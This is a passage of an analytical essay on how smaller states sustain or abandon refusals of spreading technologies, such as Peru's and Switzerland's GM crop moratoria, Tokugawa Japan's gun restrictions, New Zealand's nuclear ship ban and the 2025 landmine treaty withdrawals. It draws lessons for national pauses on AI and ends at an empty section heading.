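# What lets smaller states keep refusing a technology that is spreading worldwide, and what follows for AI

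## What refusing a technology means and how to tell whether it lasts

In December 2011 Peru passed a ten-year ban on planting genetically modified (GM) crops, plants whose genes scientists have altered in the laboratory, or importing seed for them. In January 2021, eleven months before the ban was due to expire, Congress overrode the government's objections and extended it to the end of 2035. Peru kept importing GM maize and soya throughout, because the law exempts grain for food, animal feed and processing.

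Peru is one of several smaller states that have tried to refuse a technology while most of the world adopted it. Governments have done this with GM crops, nuclear weapons, nuclear-powered ships, landmines and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) services. Some of these refusals outlasted the politicians who made them, and others ended within a few years. This record now matters for AI because people ask whether small countries can keep certain AI systems off their own territory, and whether a pause by them could slow AI development anywhere else.

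### Refusals and their lookalikes

A *refusal* here is a government's decision to keep out a technology that is available and that some people in the country want, so a landlocked country's ban on offshore drilling does not count. A *pause* is a refusal with an end date or a condition for ending it, and a *restriction* is a refusal that covers only some uses, users or products. Peru's law is both a pause and a restriction. A *reversal* is the repeal, suspension or open non-enforcement of a refusal. A pause that ends on schedule with its condition met is not a reversal.

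A *smaller state* is one that cannot set the terms on which the technology spreads. This depends on the technology, so Mexico counts as a smaller state for GM maize despite its large population and economy. Switzerland also counts, although it is rich.

Several things can be mistaken for refusal. A country with no nuclear power stations may lack the money for one, which can be tested by asking what its government would do if the price fell. Slow adoption is harder to spot because people can wrongly attribute it to a ban. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, describes how mechanised sawmills went unbuilt in England for centuries because inventors and investors wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. A state that cannot buy advanced computer chips because the supplier's government withholds an export licence has not refused them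 either, though its ministers may later say they did without the chips on principle.

Real cases mix these. Sweden pursued nuclear weapons from the 1940s, could make them by the late 1950s, and formally renounced them in 1968. *Efficacy of AI Activism*, an essay on protest movements against technologies, attributes this to the weapons' doubtful deterrent value, the strain on the welfare budget and a turn in public opinion. Although cost was one of the reasons, the decision was still a refusal, because Sweden could have built the bomb and people in its government had wanted it.

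### Where in the chain a state refuses

A government can refuse a technology at any stage on its way to users. For most purposes, four stages, or *layers*, are enough: development, production or hosting, import, and use. Peru and Switzerland have both refused at some layers and left others open. Switzerland has had a moratorium on GM farming since a popular vote in 2005. *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, a page by the SECB, the country's expert committee on biosafety, describes the Swiss rules.

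| Layer | GM crops in Peru | GM crops in Switzerland | The same layer for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Open for research in closed facilities | Open for field trials | Training a model |
| Production or hosting | Closed | Closed for commercial growing | Running a model in a domestic data centre |
| Import | Closed for seed, open for grain | Open for food and feed with a permit | Letting residents reach a foreign AI service or download a model |
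| Use | Open: people and animals may eat GM products | Open: people and animals may eat GM products | Using a model at work, at school or in government |

Peru's 2021 law, the Congreso de la República's *Ley que modifica la Ley 29811*, bars only genetically modified organisms, including aquatic ones, that are meant for cultivation or breeding and would end up in the open environment.

The right-hand column differs from the others because only a few companies in a few countries build *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In most smaller states the development layer is therefore empty, and a ban on training frontier models would forbid something that nobody in the country is doing. People there who want the technology want to import or use it. Those two layers are hard to separate for an *open-weight model*, whose files anyone can download and run, because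 a single imported copy can allow years of private use.

*Leakage* is the share of the refused activity that goes on anyway, through smuggling or other ways round the rule. Smuggled seed is the classic form. Peru has a different one, because the grain it imports as maize feed is still seed and could be planted.

### Three ways to measure lasting

The obvious measure of whether a refusal lasts is how many years it has been in force. Peru's ban is almost fifteen years old and Switzerland's is twenty-one. Years in force are harder to interpret when the refusal is a pause, because each end date forces a new decision. The Swiss moratorium first ran to 27 November 2010, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* (2009). In that document the government asked for three more years to "win time" for research. The extension to 2025 was the fourth, according to the ETH Board's *Gene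 Technology Act*, and in June 2025 Parliament voted for another five years instead of the two originally proposed. Swissinfo reported that the government argued for the longer term and that the Senate passed it with no votes against and two abstentions.

When a government pauses a technology to prepare for it, the pause can last as long as the preparation is unfinished. Peru's GM ban gave the country ten years to train regulators, build laboratories and map the native varieties that GM plants might cross with. By the end of 2022, the state had published studies of maize, potato, cotton, tomato, squash, trout and ornamental fish, and others were close to done. But of the four testing laboratories accredited since 2016, two had given up their accreditation and one had closed. These figures come from the environment ministry's tenth annual report to Congress on the ban, *X Informe Anual al Congreso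 de la República* (Ministerio del Ambiente, 2023).

The second measure is coverage, meaning how much of the activity the refusal reaches. Peru and Switzerland both score high if the activity is growing GM crops, but low if it is having anything to do with them. Coverage can also shrink without a change in the law. Gene editing can alter a plant without adding foreign DNA, and in 2026 Peru's environment ministry approved guidelines for deciding, case by case, whether a gene-edited organism counts as modified, according to *Peru Releases Gene Editing Guidelines* (2026) from ISAAA, an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology. Organisms judged not to be modified fall outside the moratorium without a vote in Congress. When the Swiss Parliament passed the fourth extension of its moratorium, it likewise asked the government for a proposal on authorising new breeding techniques.

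Leakage is the third measure and by far the hardest to get right. Peru's records are unusually good but still need careful reading. Between 2016 and 2022, inspectors made 625 checks on imported seed and ornamental fish and found modified organisms once, in a 2018 shipment that they turned away. The ministry therefore calls its border control 100% effective. Yet over the same period, inspectors tested 2,201 maize fields inside the country and found GM plants in 327 of them, or 14.85%.

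The ministry thinks the main cause is the feed grain. It reaches local markets, where farmers buy it and sow it. About 93% of the fields that tested positive were in one northern region, Piura, where poor farmers had, over generations of plants, saved seed from those that survived insects. They had unknowingly selected for an insect-resistance gene, and they now treat the maize as a local variety, which they call "pato". More than 65% of farmers in the lower Piura valley use it. The ministry has ruled out punishing the farmers.

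Peru's national leakage rate is probably not 15%, because the inspections were not a random sample. Inspectors kept returning to places where earlier inspections had found positives, though they found none in the regions of San Martín and Arequipa. The report also contradicts itself. Elsewhere in it, the Ministerio del Ambiente puts the positive maize fields at 250, which would make the rate about 11%. *Avances en la Ley de Moratoria a los OVM 2011-2020* (Echegaray Alfaro, 2020), a presentation that the then environment minister gave to a committee of Congress, reports 231 positives in 1,734 maize samples, or 13.3%. All three rates are consistent with a ban that has held across most of the country but failed badly in one valley.

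### The sum a refusing government faces

Governments rarely drop a refusal because somebody has disproved the original reason for it. More often the balance of costs has moved. The sum below is this reference's own simplification and not a result from the literature. A refusal holds while

(1 − L)(H − G) + R − P − E > 0

H is the harm that a complete refusal would avoid and G is the gain it would forgo, both as the decision-makers count them. L is leakage, from 0 for none to 1 for a refusal that stops nothing. It multiplies both H and G because activity that leaks through brings both harm and gain. R is the reward from outsiders, such as the extra that a buyer pays for GM-free grain. P is the size of possible penalties from outsiders, weighted by how likely they are. E is the cost of enforcement.

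These letters cover much of what decides real cases. *Trade pressure*, meaning threats or promises about market access, tariffs or trade rulings, can count as P or R. So can *aid dependence*, meaning reliance on grants, food or budget support from a donor who wants the technology admitted or kept out. Zambia was in this position over GM food aid, and Palau over nuclear weapons. *Alliance pressure*, a protector's threat to withdraw military cooperation, counts as P. The phrase "as the people who make the decision count them" also brings in *elite interests*, the gains and losses of the groups able to make or break the government's decision. For example, G stays low when a ban ruins farmers whose support no minister needs.

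Suppose H = 100, G = 70, R = 5, P = 10 and E = 8. If a tenth of the activity leaks, the sum is 0.9 × 30 + 5 − 10 − 8 = +14, and the refusal holds. If leakage rises to 0.6, the first term falls to 12 and the total to −1, because the government still bears the full enforcement costs and penalties but stops less than half of the activity. The tipping point is a leakage of about 0.57. If leakage stays at 0.1 but the technology improves, raising G from 70 to 90, the total is −4. The refusal is then no longer worthwhile, even though neither smuggling nor foreign pressure has increased.

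When G is greater than H, leakage raises the sum instead of lowering it. Suppose a government privately thinks the technology is worth having (H = 70, G = 100) but receives 30 from outsiders for keeping it out, faces no penalties and spends 5 on enforcement. The sum is −2 at a leakage of 0.1 and +13 at 0.6. The government loses less by keeping the ban on paper when many people ignore it, and as long as the outsiders go on paying, it has no reason to enforce the ban or repeal it. So a ban's long survival in law is weak evidence that the refusal is working, and the three measures should be considered together.

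H is also smaller when the harm can come from abroad whatever the state does. Italy gave up nuclear power after a referendum in 1987 but has continued to import electricity from reactors in neighbouring countries. Its refusal removed the risk of an accident in Italy but not the risk from reactors across the border. If borders do nothing to contain a harm, H can be close to zero for a single small country even if the harm is enormous, and then almost any G makes the sum negative. Much of the argument about AI pauses depends on whether the feared harm is of this kind.

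The sum treats harm as proportional to leakage, which is roughly right for pesticide use but may be badly wrong for pollen, or for a dangerous model that has to leak only once to cause the harm. It also treats E and L as independent, although spending more on inspectors should lower leakage. The sum also omits inertia. An *entrenched rule* is one that an ordinary majority cannot repeal, such as a constitutional clause, and it can keep a refusal in place for years after the sum turns negative. Nobody can observe H and G directly, so the signs and directions are more useful than any total.

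### Earlier surveys, and the cases they miss

Two collections of cases come closest to this subject, and both began with AI in mind. One is the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. It defines a resisted technological temptation as a situation in which an actor could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not fall directly on that actor. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, examined three cases: geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate), nuclear power, and human challenge trials, in which doctors infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering would avoid $1–10 trillion in damage a year, at a cost about a thousand times smaller.

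*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws four lessons. Social norms can stop a valuable technology, especially when enforceable rules back them. Scientists have most influence early on, before there is an industry. Regulators lean towards refusal because they are blamed for approving something that goes wrong and get little credit for approving something that goes well. Limiting deployment also slows development. American reactors were getting cheaper with each doubling of capacity until about 1970, after which regulation and public opposition meant fewer plants and fewer chances to learn. This last lesson may not apply to small countries, because the United States was a large part of the world's reactor market, while a state that decides against building two reactors barely reduces the experience the industry gains.

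Korzekwa also found that norms are local. Building a reactor is far more acceptable in France than in Italy, for example, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to refuse alone. Korzekwa's main doubt about the exercise is over who would have received the value. If a technology's benefits are spread thinly, nobody in particular was tempted, and the temptation resisted may have been nearer $10 billion than $1 trillion. In that case, G was small for the people deciding, even if it was large for society.

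Maas's history of technological restraint is broader and looser. Maas counts indefinite decisions not to develop a technology, or at least not to deploy it, as well as long delays that nobody intended. The examples in the Verfassungsblog essay range from Tokugawa Japan's 250 years without firearms to the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. Maas later counted about 160 candidate cases and said that many still needed a good deal of analysis. Some already look doubtful. Maas attributes the decline of the electric car in the early twentieth century to a taste for engines that seemed more manly, but the limits of batteries at the time explain it at least as well. Maas concludes in the essay that states have shown restraint more often than their interests would predict, but that AI lacks several of the features that made restraint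 easier, including a long wait before any profitable use.

Neither collection covers smaller states in much detail. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists global organisations and large countries as the key actors for geoengineering, and drug companies and ethics boards for challenge trials. Only its entry on nuclear power is about national governments choosing differently from one another. GM crops, fracking and various weapons "in some countries" appear further down, among the cases that nobody has investigated. The deliberate abandonments that Maas lists are mostly American and Soviet, including missile defence, radiological weapons and a Soviet internet. A superpower that cancels its own project faces no outside supplier and no protector, so P hardly applies. The AI Impacts definition also requires that the harms fall on someone else, which excludes states that refuse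 a technology because they fear harm to themselves, such as Peru, which was worried about its own maize.

Newer writing on AI has kept the same focus. *The Closing Window* (2026) asks whether major governments could still restrain frontier AI if they came to think it too dangerous. Its plan depends on gathering large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and tracking chip production, but few smaller states have large clusters or produce chips. The AI Resist List, a public database described in Tech Policy Press' *The World Is Already Resisting AI*, covers cases from around the world, but it records lawsuits, labour organising and community campaigns rather than government decisions.

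A larger difficulty is how writers decide which cases belong on such lists. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, collected failures in his book *The Coming Wave*: the Ottoman Empire without a printing press until 1727, Japan closed to the world for almost 300 years, and imperial China turning away British manufactures. *Efficacy of AI Activism* quotes his conclusion, "None of it worked", in order to dispute it. Tokugawa Japan is a failure on Suleyman's list and a success on Maas's, though the facts are much the same in both. Suleyman looked at how the policy ended, and Maas looked at how long it ran. Two and a half centuries would be a remarkable result for any AI policy.

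AI Impacts looked for promising examples of resistance by brainstorming and asking around, then picked one to study. This method can show whether resistance is possible, but not how common it is. Maas thinks people remember failures to stop a technology better than successes, because new weapons are more visible than unbuilt ones, and because people decide afterwards that whatever a state gave up was never going to work. For refusals by smaller states, there is also a bias towards successes, since governments and campaigners like to tell the story of a small country that stood firm. The famous cases tend to be dramatic failures or proud successes. Many others fall in between, such as bans that lapsed without debate, moratoria that committees quietly renewed, and proposals that ministers dropped after a call from an embassy. These dropped proposals may be the most numerous, and they leave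 almost no record.

No one can calculate a success rate from cases like these, and explanations drawn from them may be wrong too. The famous cases often became famous because a powerful country publicly pressured a weak one, so outside pressure will look decisive. States also choose when to refuse, and they tend to do it when they have little to lose. When a Swiss chamber extends a ban on GM crops without a single vote against, the likeliest explanation is that few people with influence in Switzerland wanted to grow them. The ban's twenty-one years are therefore poor evidence of whether a similar ban would last in a country whose farmers are asking for the seed.

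## Economic rivalry, military threat and pressure from allies

Swiss farmers can do without GM seed partly because most farmers in neighbouring countries do without it too. A refusal is harder to keep when a country's rivals take up the technology and gain from it. A common argument holds that in this position no single state can hold out, however sincere its government is. The argument has four premises:

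1. The technology gives a large advantage to states that adopt it.
2. Rival states adopt it.
3. A state that refuses it falls behind those rivals.
4. Falling behind forces a reversal, because the government takes fright or because a stronger rival defeats it.

If all four are true, a smaller state can choose when to give in but not whether to.

### The argument in economic history

The economic historian Joel Mokyr has done the most to ground this reasoning in history. In *Creative Forces*, a 1993 essay in the magazine *Reason*, Mokyr explained why European rulers so often let inventors proceed. New techniques always had opponents at home, but a ruler who sided with the opponents risked a rival nation adopting the idea or the inventors moving abroad. Mokyr thought that rulers of conservative countries, from Peter the Great to Atatürk, had understood that their political survival depended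 on giving inventors more freedom. In a later paper, *Creativity, Diversity, and Technological Development* (2005), Mokyr names Europe's political fragmentation as one reason why a fairly free market in ideas could grow there in the late seventeenth century.

Mokyr also explains why there is resistance to overcome in the first place. As Mokyr (1997), in *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, points out, almost every new technique makes somebody worse off, and the market gives these people little help. Someone who likes a new product can buy it. Someone who dislikes it can only decline to buy, and has no control over what everybody else does. So the losers turn to politics. In slightly changed notation, Mokyr writes a society's decision on a new technique as

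D = aM + bB + (1 − a − b)V

Here M is the market outcome (1 for adoption, 0 for rejection), B is the decision of an authorised body such as a parliament, a court or a dictator, and V is the result of a popular vote. The weights a and b are the shares of decisions settled by the market and by the authorised body. A refusal is possible only when a is below 1, meaning that the market does not settle every decision. Rivalry between states presumably influences the people who decide B, since they may lose office, or a war, if they decide badly.

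Mokyr makes a weaker claim than the four premises do. In his account, technology has stagnated or changed very slowly for most of history, and the rapid progress of the modern West is the exception. He claims that open economies rarely get stuck with an inferior technology, because they face competition from outside. He gives the example of the United States, where colour television kept its low-definition picture for decades. Americans put up with the worse picture, and nothing forced them to change sooner. Falling behind does not always do enough harm to make a country reverse course.

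Whether it hurts enough depends on what the lag exposes a country to. In the sum set out earlier, G stood for the gain that a refusal forgoes. It helps to split it in two:

G = g + p × d

The first part, g, is the ordinary benefit of the technology, such as cheaper food or faster growth. The second part is p × d, where p is the decision-makers' estimate of the probability of a war in which the technology would matter, and d is the extra loss from fighting that war without it. If nothing leaks and there are no outside rewards, penalties or enforcement costs, the refusal holds while H, the harm it avoids, is greater than G. With H = 50, g = 10 and d = 1,000, the refusal holds as long as the government puts the chance of such a war below 4%. At 2%, G is 30. At 8%, G is 90 and the refusal fails, even though the technology has not changed.

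Economic rivalry works mostly through g, which can grow a little each year as adopters get richer. Governments can tolerate a slow loss for a long time, especially if voters do not connect it with the refusal. Military threat works through p, which can change within weeks. This may be why Mokyr's two rulers are Peter the Great and Atatürk, who had both seen foreign armies beat their own.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

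The best-known counterexample to the competition argument is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868. Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, made it famous in his 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*. According to Kirkus Reviews' summary, guns had proved superior to swords in Japan by 1575 and Japanese weapons were arguably ahead of European ones, but after 1637 the Japanese turned away from guns for more than 200 years, until the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with his warships. Perrin also concluded that a country without economic growth can still be prosperous and civilised. The historian Watt (1979), reviewing the book in *a giant step back*, admired the storytelling but could not see that the episode proved this "at all".

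Historians of Japan have a more basic objection, that the Japanese did not give up guns. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun*, collects their findings. The decree behind the story, the Sword Hunt of 1588, ordered villagers to hand over firearms along with other weapons, but officials were mainly after swords, because the right to carry a long and a short sword marked out the warrior class. Villagers kept guns for hunting and for driving animals off their crops, and they often had more of them than the warriors did. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers owned over 1,000 guns and the lord's warriors 200. A survey of part of the Kumamoto domain found 1,630 guns in villagers' hands in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. After a rising in 1637–38 in which peasants did use guns against their lords, one lord confiscated 324 firearms from the surviving rebels, but his successor returned them in 1639.

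Enomoto argues that Japan's restraint applied to private violence. In 1610 the shogunate threatened to wipe out any village that used guns, bows or spears in a quarrel over land or water. Lords and villagers also had an informal understanding that neither would shoot at the other, and each village decided which of its members could be trusted with a gun. Japan's strict modern gun laws originated separately, when the American occupation disarmed the population after 1945.

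Tokugawa Japan is therefore a poor example of refusing a technology, though Maas lists it as one and credits it with 250 years without firearms. By the definitions used here, the shogunate restricted firearms. It allowed ownership under licence and controlled production, at first by confining it to a few approved gunsmiths. Output fell, and gunsmiths in Sakai, one of the main centres, went from making 3,883 guns in 1653 to about 500 a year at the end of the century. Gun design also stagnated. According to MLIT, Japan's land and transport ministry, the matchlock remained the dominant Japanese firearm for more than three centuries, while Western armies moved on to newer types. Perrin was right that Japan fell behind, but wrong about the guns in the villages.

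Tokugawa Japan could safely forgo better guns because nobody nearby was likely to attack it. Japanese armies had left Korea in 1598, the shogunate defeated its last major domestic enemy in 1615, and the isolation policies of the 1630s ended most foreign entanglements. In *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, the blogger lupusyonderboy quotes the military historian Peter Lorge's conclusion that peace had "rendered irrelevant" the gunpowder revolution. Japan's European rivals kept building better guns throughout, but for two centuries they were too far away to matter.

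Rivalry between Japanese lords did not disappear either. The lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn gunmaking in Kunitomo, the town that made guns for the shogun, and then opened a hidden gunworks that MLIT says produced weapons until the nineteenth century. Competition spread guns on a small scale, as supporters of the competition argument would expect, even in a country that was supposed to be an exception. It did so on a large scale after Perry arrived in 1853, and within fifteen years Japanese armies were fighting a civil war with imported rifles. A smaller state can copy little from this case unless it too has an ocean around it and a government that can police every rival at home.

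### New Zealand and the nuclear ships

New Zealand's refusal is better documented and much closer to what a modern small state might try. New Zealand, Australia and the United States had been allies under the ANZUS treaty since 1951. A Labour government excluded nuclear-powered ships from New Zealand in 1972, and a conservative National Party government dropped the exclusion in 1976. Labour won again in July 1984 under David Lange, promising to keep out nuclear-powered and nuclear-armed ships.

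The test came in January 1985, when the United States asked to send the destroyer USS *Buchanan* to New Zealand. The ship ran on conventional fuel, but the US Navy's policy was to neither confirm nor deny that any ship carried nuclear weapons. Kevin Short, a New Zealand air force officer, wrote a history of the dispute, *The ANZUS Rift* (1999), at a US military college. It quotes a New Zealand recollection that the elderly ship almost certainly carried no nuclear weapons, but that "near-certainty was not now enough for us". New Zealand refused the visit in February.

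Washington's response was quick and almost entirely military. By August 1985 it had cancelled 22 joint exercises, according to *Trouble in the Family* (Hanson, 1987). It also cut off most intelligence sharing and closed an American staff college to New Zealand officers. In April 1986 the State Department warned that putting the ban into law would be a "material breach" of the treaty. On 11 August the Secretary of State, George Shultz, formally suspended the American commitment to defend New Zealand. Parliament passed the law anyway in June 1987. It bars nuclear-powered ships altogether and lets the prime minister admit a warship only if satisfied that it carries no nuclear weapons. The prime minister can judge this from other evidence, so the American navy does not have to confirm or deny whether a ship carries nuclear weapons.

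#### Trade and the cost of the policy

Short records discussion of economic sanctions in Congress, but the administration limited its punishment to military cooperation and contact between senior officials. The absence of trade penalties mattered a great deal because the United States bought 13–15% of New Zealand's exports, about as much as Britain, Japan or Australia. New Zealand may still have suffered some indirect damage. Fisher (1989), in *Dealing with Wayward New Zealand*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, reports that Britain muted its support for New Zealand in trade disputes with the European Common Market. Fisher was arguing that the policy was a mistake, and gives no figures.

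A separate dispute suggests that the New Zealand government, which had given up an American security guarantee, might have been more flexible under trade pressure. In 1986 France held up some New Zealand farm goods while it sought the release of two agents whom a New Zealand court had convicted over the bombing of the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior*. That July, New Zealand handed them over to French custody under a settlement that also protected its butter sales to Europe.

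Most of the harm from the ship ban fell on the armed forces. New Zealand lost its favoured status for buying American military spare parts. Short returned to a maritime patrol squadron in 1987 and found so few exercises that it was hard to keep crews ready. In 1999 Short wrote that the forces were still struggling to find training. Fisher reported that more officers were resigning. Short thought it ironic that the punishment fell on the institution in New Zealand that most wanted to cooperate with the United States. This was also politically convenient for Lange, because few Labour voters were naval officers. Some cooperation continued, and the Americans kept their support base for Antarctic research in Christchurch.

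New Zealand did little to make up the loss. Lange raised defence spending somewhat, but in March 1989 a government-commissioned review proposed cutting it by 12%. In Hanson's account of the opposition to the ban, a minority of New Zealanders feared an Asian or Soviet invasion and thought of port visits as the premium on an insurance policy. The National Party's leaders supported ANZUS but did not share that fear, because any likely attacker was so far away. So p was close to zero for the leaders of the main party opposed to the ban, though not for the minority who feared invasion.

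#### Why the ban outlived the government that passed it

The 1987 Act is an ordinary law, which any majority in Parliament could repeal. In April 1989 Fisher expected National to seek a return to cooperation if it won the next election. Instead National promised in early 1990 to keep the ban, and did so after winning the election that autumn.

American pressure seems to have helped the ban survive. New Zealanders had wanted both the alliance and the ban, and only a bare majority backed the government's position when the dispute began. Support rose once Washington began punishing the country for the ban. Lange's deputy, Geoffrey Palmer, later recalled that the American reaction had cemented the policy in New Zealand's politics. National's leaders faced voters who now associated repeal with giving in to Washington.

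The penalties also shrank with time. The United States removed tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships after 1991. It signed cooperation agreements with New Zealand in 2010 and 2012 and invited its navy back to the large Pacific exercise RIMPAC. In 2016 the prime minister, John Key, let an American destroyer visit, the first US warship to do so since the dispute began. New Zealand recovered much of the military relationship without changing the law, but this took a quarter of a century.

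American political scientists usually ask why a small ally like New Zealand would risk its security guarantee at a tense moment in the Cold War. In a 2010 article in *Foreign Policy Analysis*, Amy Catalinac tested four explanations: New Zealand wanted protection without paying for it, feared that the alliance would drag it into an American war, wanted to restrain American power, or wanted more control over its own foreign policy. She interviewed 22 people who had been involved and analysed parliamentary debates on four bills between 1976 and 1984. Both sources favoured the wish for autonomy. Through the protest movement, turning away the ships had come to stand for independence. After comparing New Zealand with Australia, Catalinac suggested that allies rediscover this wish when they feel less threatened.

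The method has an obvious weakness, since politicians seldom describe themselves as free riders, either in a debate or twenty years later. Catalinac's conclusion still fits the events better than the free-riding account does, because a free rider would want to keep the American guarantee, and New Zealand let it go. Free riding could explain that choice only if the government expected American protection in a real emergency whatever the treaty said, which is possible.

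Fisher explained the ban by domestic politics, arguing that Labour's leaders gave the left and the trade unions, some of them under Soviet influence, an antinuclear policy in return for their silence on free-market reforms. That bargain could explain why Labour adopted the ban, but not why National kept it. American restraint probably mattered too. Officials in Washington held back from the harshest measures because they expected such measures to harden New Zealand's position and damage the United States' standing as leader of the Western alliance. Policymakers in Wellington concluded that they could bear the consequences. Restraint and punishment may both have strengthened the ban, so it is unclear what, other than sanctions on lamb and butter, would have weakened it.

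Washington worried less about losing access to New Zealand's harbours, which its ships had used mainly for rest and recreation, than about other countries copying the policy. According to Short, officials feared it might spread to countries including Australia, Japan, Norway, Spain, Greece and Denmark. That fear gave the United States a reason to punish even a harmless refusal. But New Zealand largely acted alone, and the nuclear-free zone that South Pacific states agreed to in 1985 let each government decide whether to allow port visits.

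### Leaving the landmine treaty

Small and middle-sized states built the landmine ban as a collective refusal from the start. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Ottawa Treaty, which forbids using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines. Members must destroy their stocks within four years, and they have destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). For years, even the large states that stayed outside the treaty, including the United States, China and Russia, mostly avoided using the weapon.

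Five members left within two months of one another. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended withdrawal, saying that the military threat to NATO states bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. Finland announced its own plan on 1 April. All five parliaments approved withdrawal by wide margins.

| State | Parliamentary vote in 2025, for and against | Withdrawal took effect |
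|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 66–14 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 107–0 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 81–1 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 157–18 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 413–15 (lower house) | 20 February 2026 |

Finland is the most instructive of the five because it had already destroyed about a million mines. It joined the treaty only in 2012, after years of hesitation over its long border with Russia, and finished destroying the mines by the end of 2015. Its armed forces now plan to buy a million new ones for about €100 million, according to The Moscow Times' *Финляндия закупит миллион противопехотных мин* (2026), which cites the Finnish broadcaster Yle. Contracts should follow by late 2027 and production in 2028, according to Zaghloul (2026), in *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*. Finland will therefore have been outside the treaty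 for two years before the first new mine is made. The purchase is a small part of the €3 billion increase in defence spending that the government announced on the same day as the withdrawal, according to Helsinki Times' *Finland plans to exit landmine ban and raise defence budget* (2025).

The treaty's exit clause helps explain the hurry. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, but if the state is at war by then, it remains bound until the war ends. The drafters meant to stop governments from dropping the ban when they were most tempted to use mines, but the clause also gives a government that fears an invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine was already at war and could not leave this way, so it says it has "suspended" the treaty, which Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow. Whatever its legal status, Ukraine's suspension is also a reversal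 by the definition used here.

Finland had expected to manage without mines. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig*, a November 2026 study by Anna Savolainen of FOI, Sweden's defence research agency, attributes Finland's change of mind mainly to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics drawn from the war in Ukraine. It also identifies political shifts in the United States and Finland, and Finland's demographic and economic circumstances, as factors.

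The Finnish ban held in 2015 and failed in 2025 because of changes in how likely an attack seemed (p) and how useful mines would be in stopping one (d). Russia's possession of mines cannot explain the difference, since Russia had never joined the treaty and had mines throughout Finland's membership.

The war does not fully explain the timing either. Finland went on destroying its stockpile after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. After the full invasion in 2022, it waited another three years before moving to leave the mine ban treaty, and it joined NATO in the meantime. Finland still wanted mines after joining the alliance, and doubts about the United States may have made them more attractive.

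Campaigners think the five governments have underestimated the harm. Overton (2026), in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades*, warns of civilian casualties and damage to humanitarian protections generally. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Finnish and Polish mines did not cause these casualties, but the total does show that H, the harm a ban avoids, has not fallen, so the withdrawals are hard to explain by a belief that mines have become safer. Zaghloul contrasts the reversal with Finland's push for global control of AI. The comparison is only partly fair, because the mine ban bound Finland but not Russia, whereas a global agreement on AI would aim to bind rivals as well.

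### Where the argument breaks, and whether threat explains it

The four premises fare differently in each case. Norway belongs in the comparison because it also borders Russia and stayed in the landmine treaty.

| Premise | Guns in Tokugawa Japan | Nuclear ships in New Zealand | Mines in Finland, Poland and the Baltic states | Mines in Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large advantage from adopting | Yes in war, little in peace | No, only an ally's goodwill | Yes, against an invasion | Smaller, on a short Arctic border |
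| Rivals adopt | Yes, but none within reach | Yes, but none within reach | Yes, throughout | Yes, throughout |
| Refuser falls behind | Yes, in gun design | Only in training and intelligence | Yes | Yes, to some extent |
| Falling behind forces reversal | Not until after 1853 | No | Yes, in 2025–26 | No |

For Japan, the competition argument failed while its rivals were out of reach, then quickly succeeded. For New Zealand, it failed at the start, because hosting another country's nuclear weapons gave it no military advantage of its own. The pressure on New Zealand came from an ally rather than a rival, and the argument barely covers pressure from allies. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states are the only cases here in which all four premises held while the countries were still refusing.

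The most visible difference between New Zealand and the states that reversed is that those states faced a near and rising threat. Defence budgets are better evidence of how governments judge a threat than their stated reasons, because budgets commit money, while any government can cite security when it wants to drop a restriction. Finland planned to raise defence spending to 3% of GDP by 2029, while New Zealand's review proposed a cut, which suggests that the two countries judged their dangers differently.

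Norway has stayed in the mine ban treaty despite bordering Russia, so a threatening neighbour is not enough to make a state leave. Its border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long, against more than 1,300 for Finland, and runs through thinly populated Arctic country, so mines would do less for its defence. Geography may be the whole explanation, but Norway also hosted the 1997 negotiations on the treaty's text, and a government that has invested its reputation in a ban may count H differently. When Finland announced its exit, Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, regretted the decision and argued that weakening the commitment would reduce the stigma that discourages others from using mines. We cannot tell from Norway alone how much of its choice came from geography and how much from its diplomacy. Sweden, which has no land border with Russia, has also stayed in, and reads the treaty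 so strictly that FOI expects difficulties when Swedish forces operate alongside Finland's.

The effect of pressure from an ally also depends on how threatened a state is. New Zealand could accept losing its American security guarantee because it did not expect to need one. A state with a hostile neighbour would have to give that loss full weight, so the neighbour makes refusal harder in two ways, through p and through P, the penalty a protector can impose. None of the three cases is a direct test of this. Palau, which gave way to Washington over its nuclear ban, needed American money more than it feared an invasion. A country with no enemies nearby can still depend on foreign markets, and New Zealand never had to find out whether it would keep its ban if that meant losing its exports to the United States.

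## Trade pressure

Mexico sells about four-fifths of its exports to the United States, and it risked that market in 2020 when it set out to restrict GM maize, almost all of which it buys from American farmers. By March 2025 it had dropped its limits on importing and eating GM maize and amended its constitution to ban planting it.

The pressure on Mexico came from a seller. Countries that export a technology, or goods made with it, push other states to open their markets, and their threats count towards P in the sum set out earlier. Buyers who dislike the technology encourage states to abstain by paying more for goods made without it or refusing goods made with it. This counts as R, the reward for abstaining.

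### Buyers who reward abstaining

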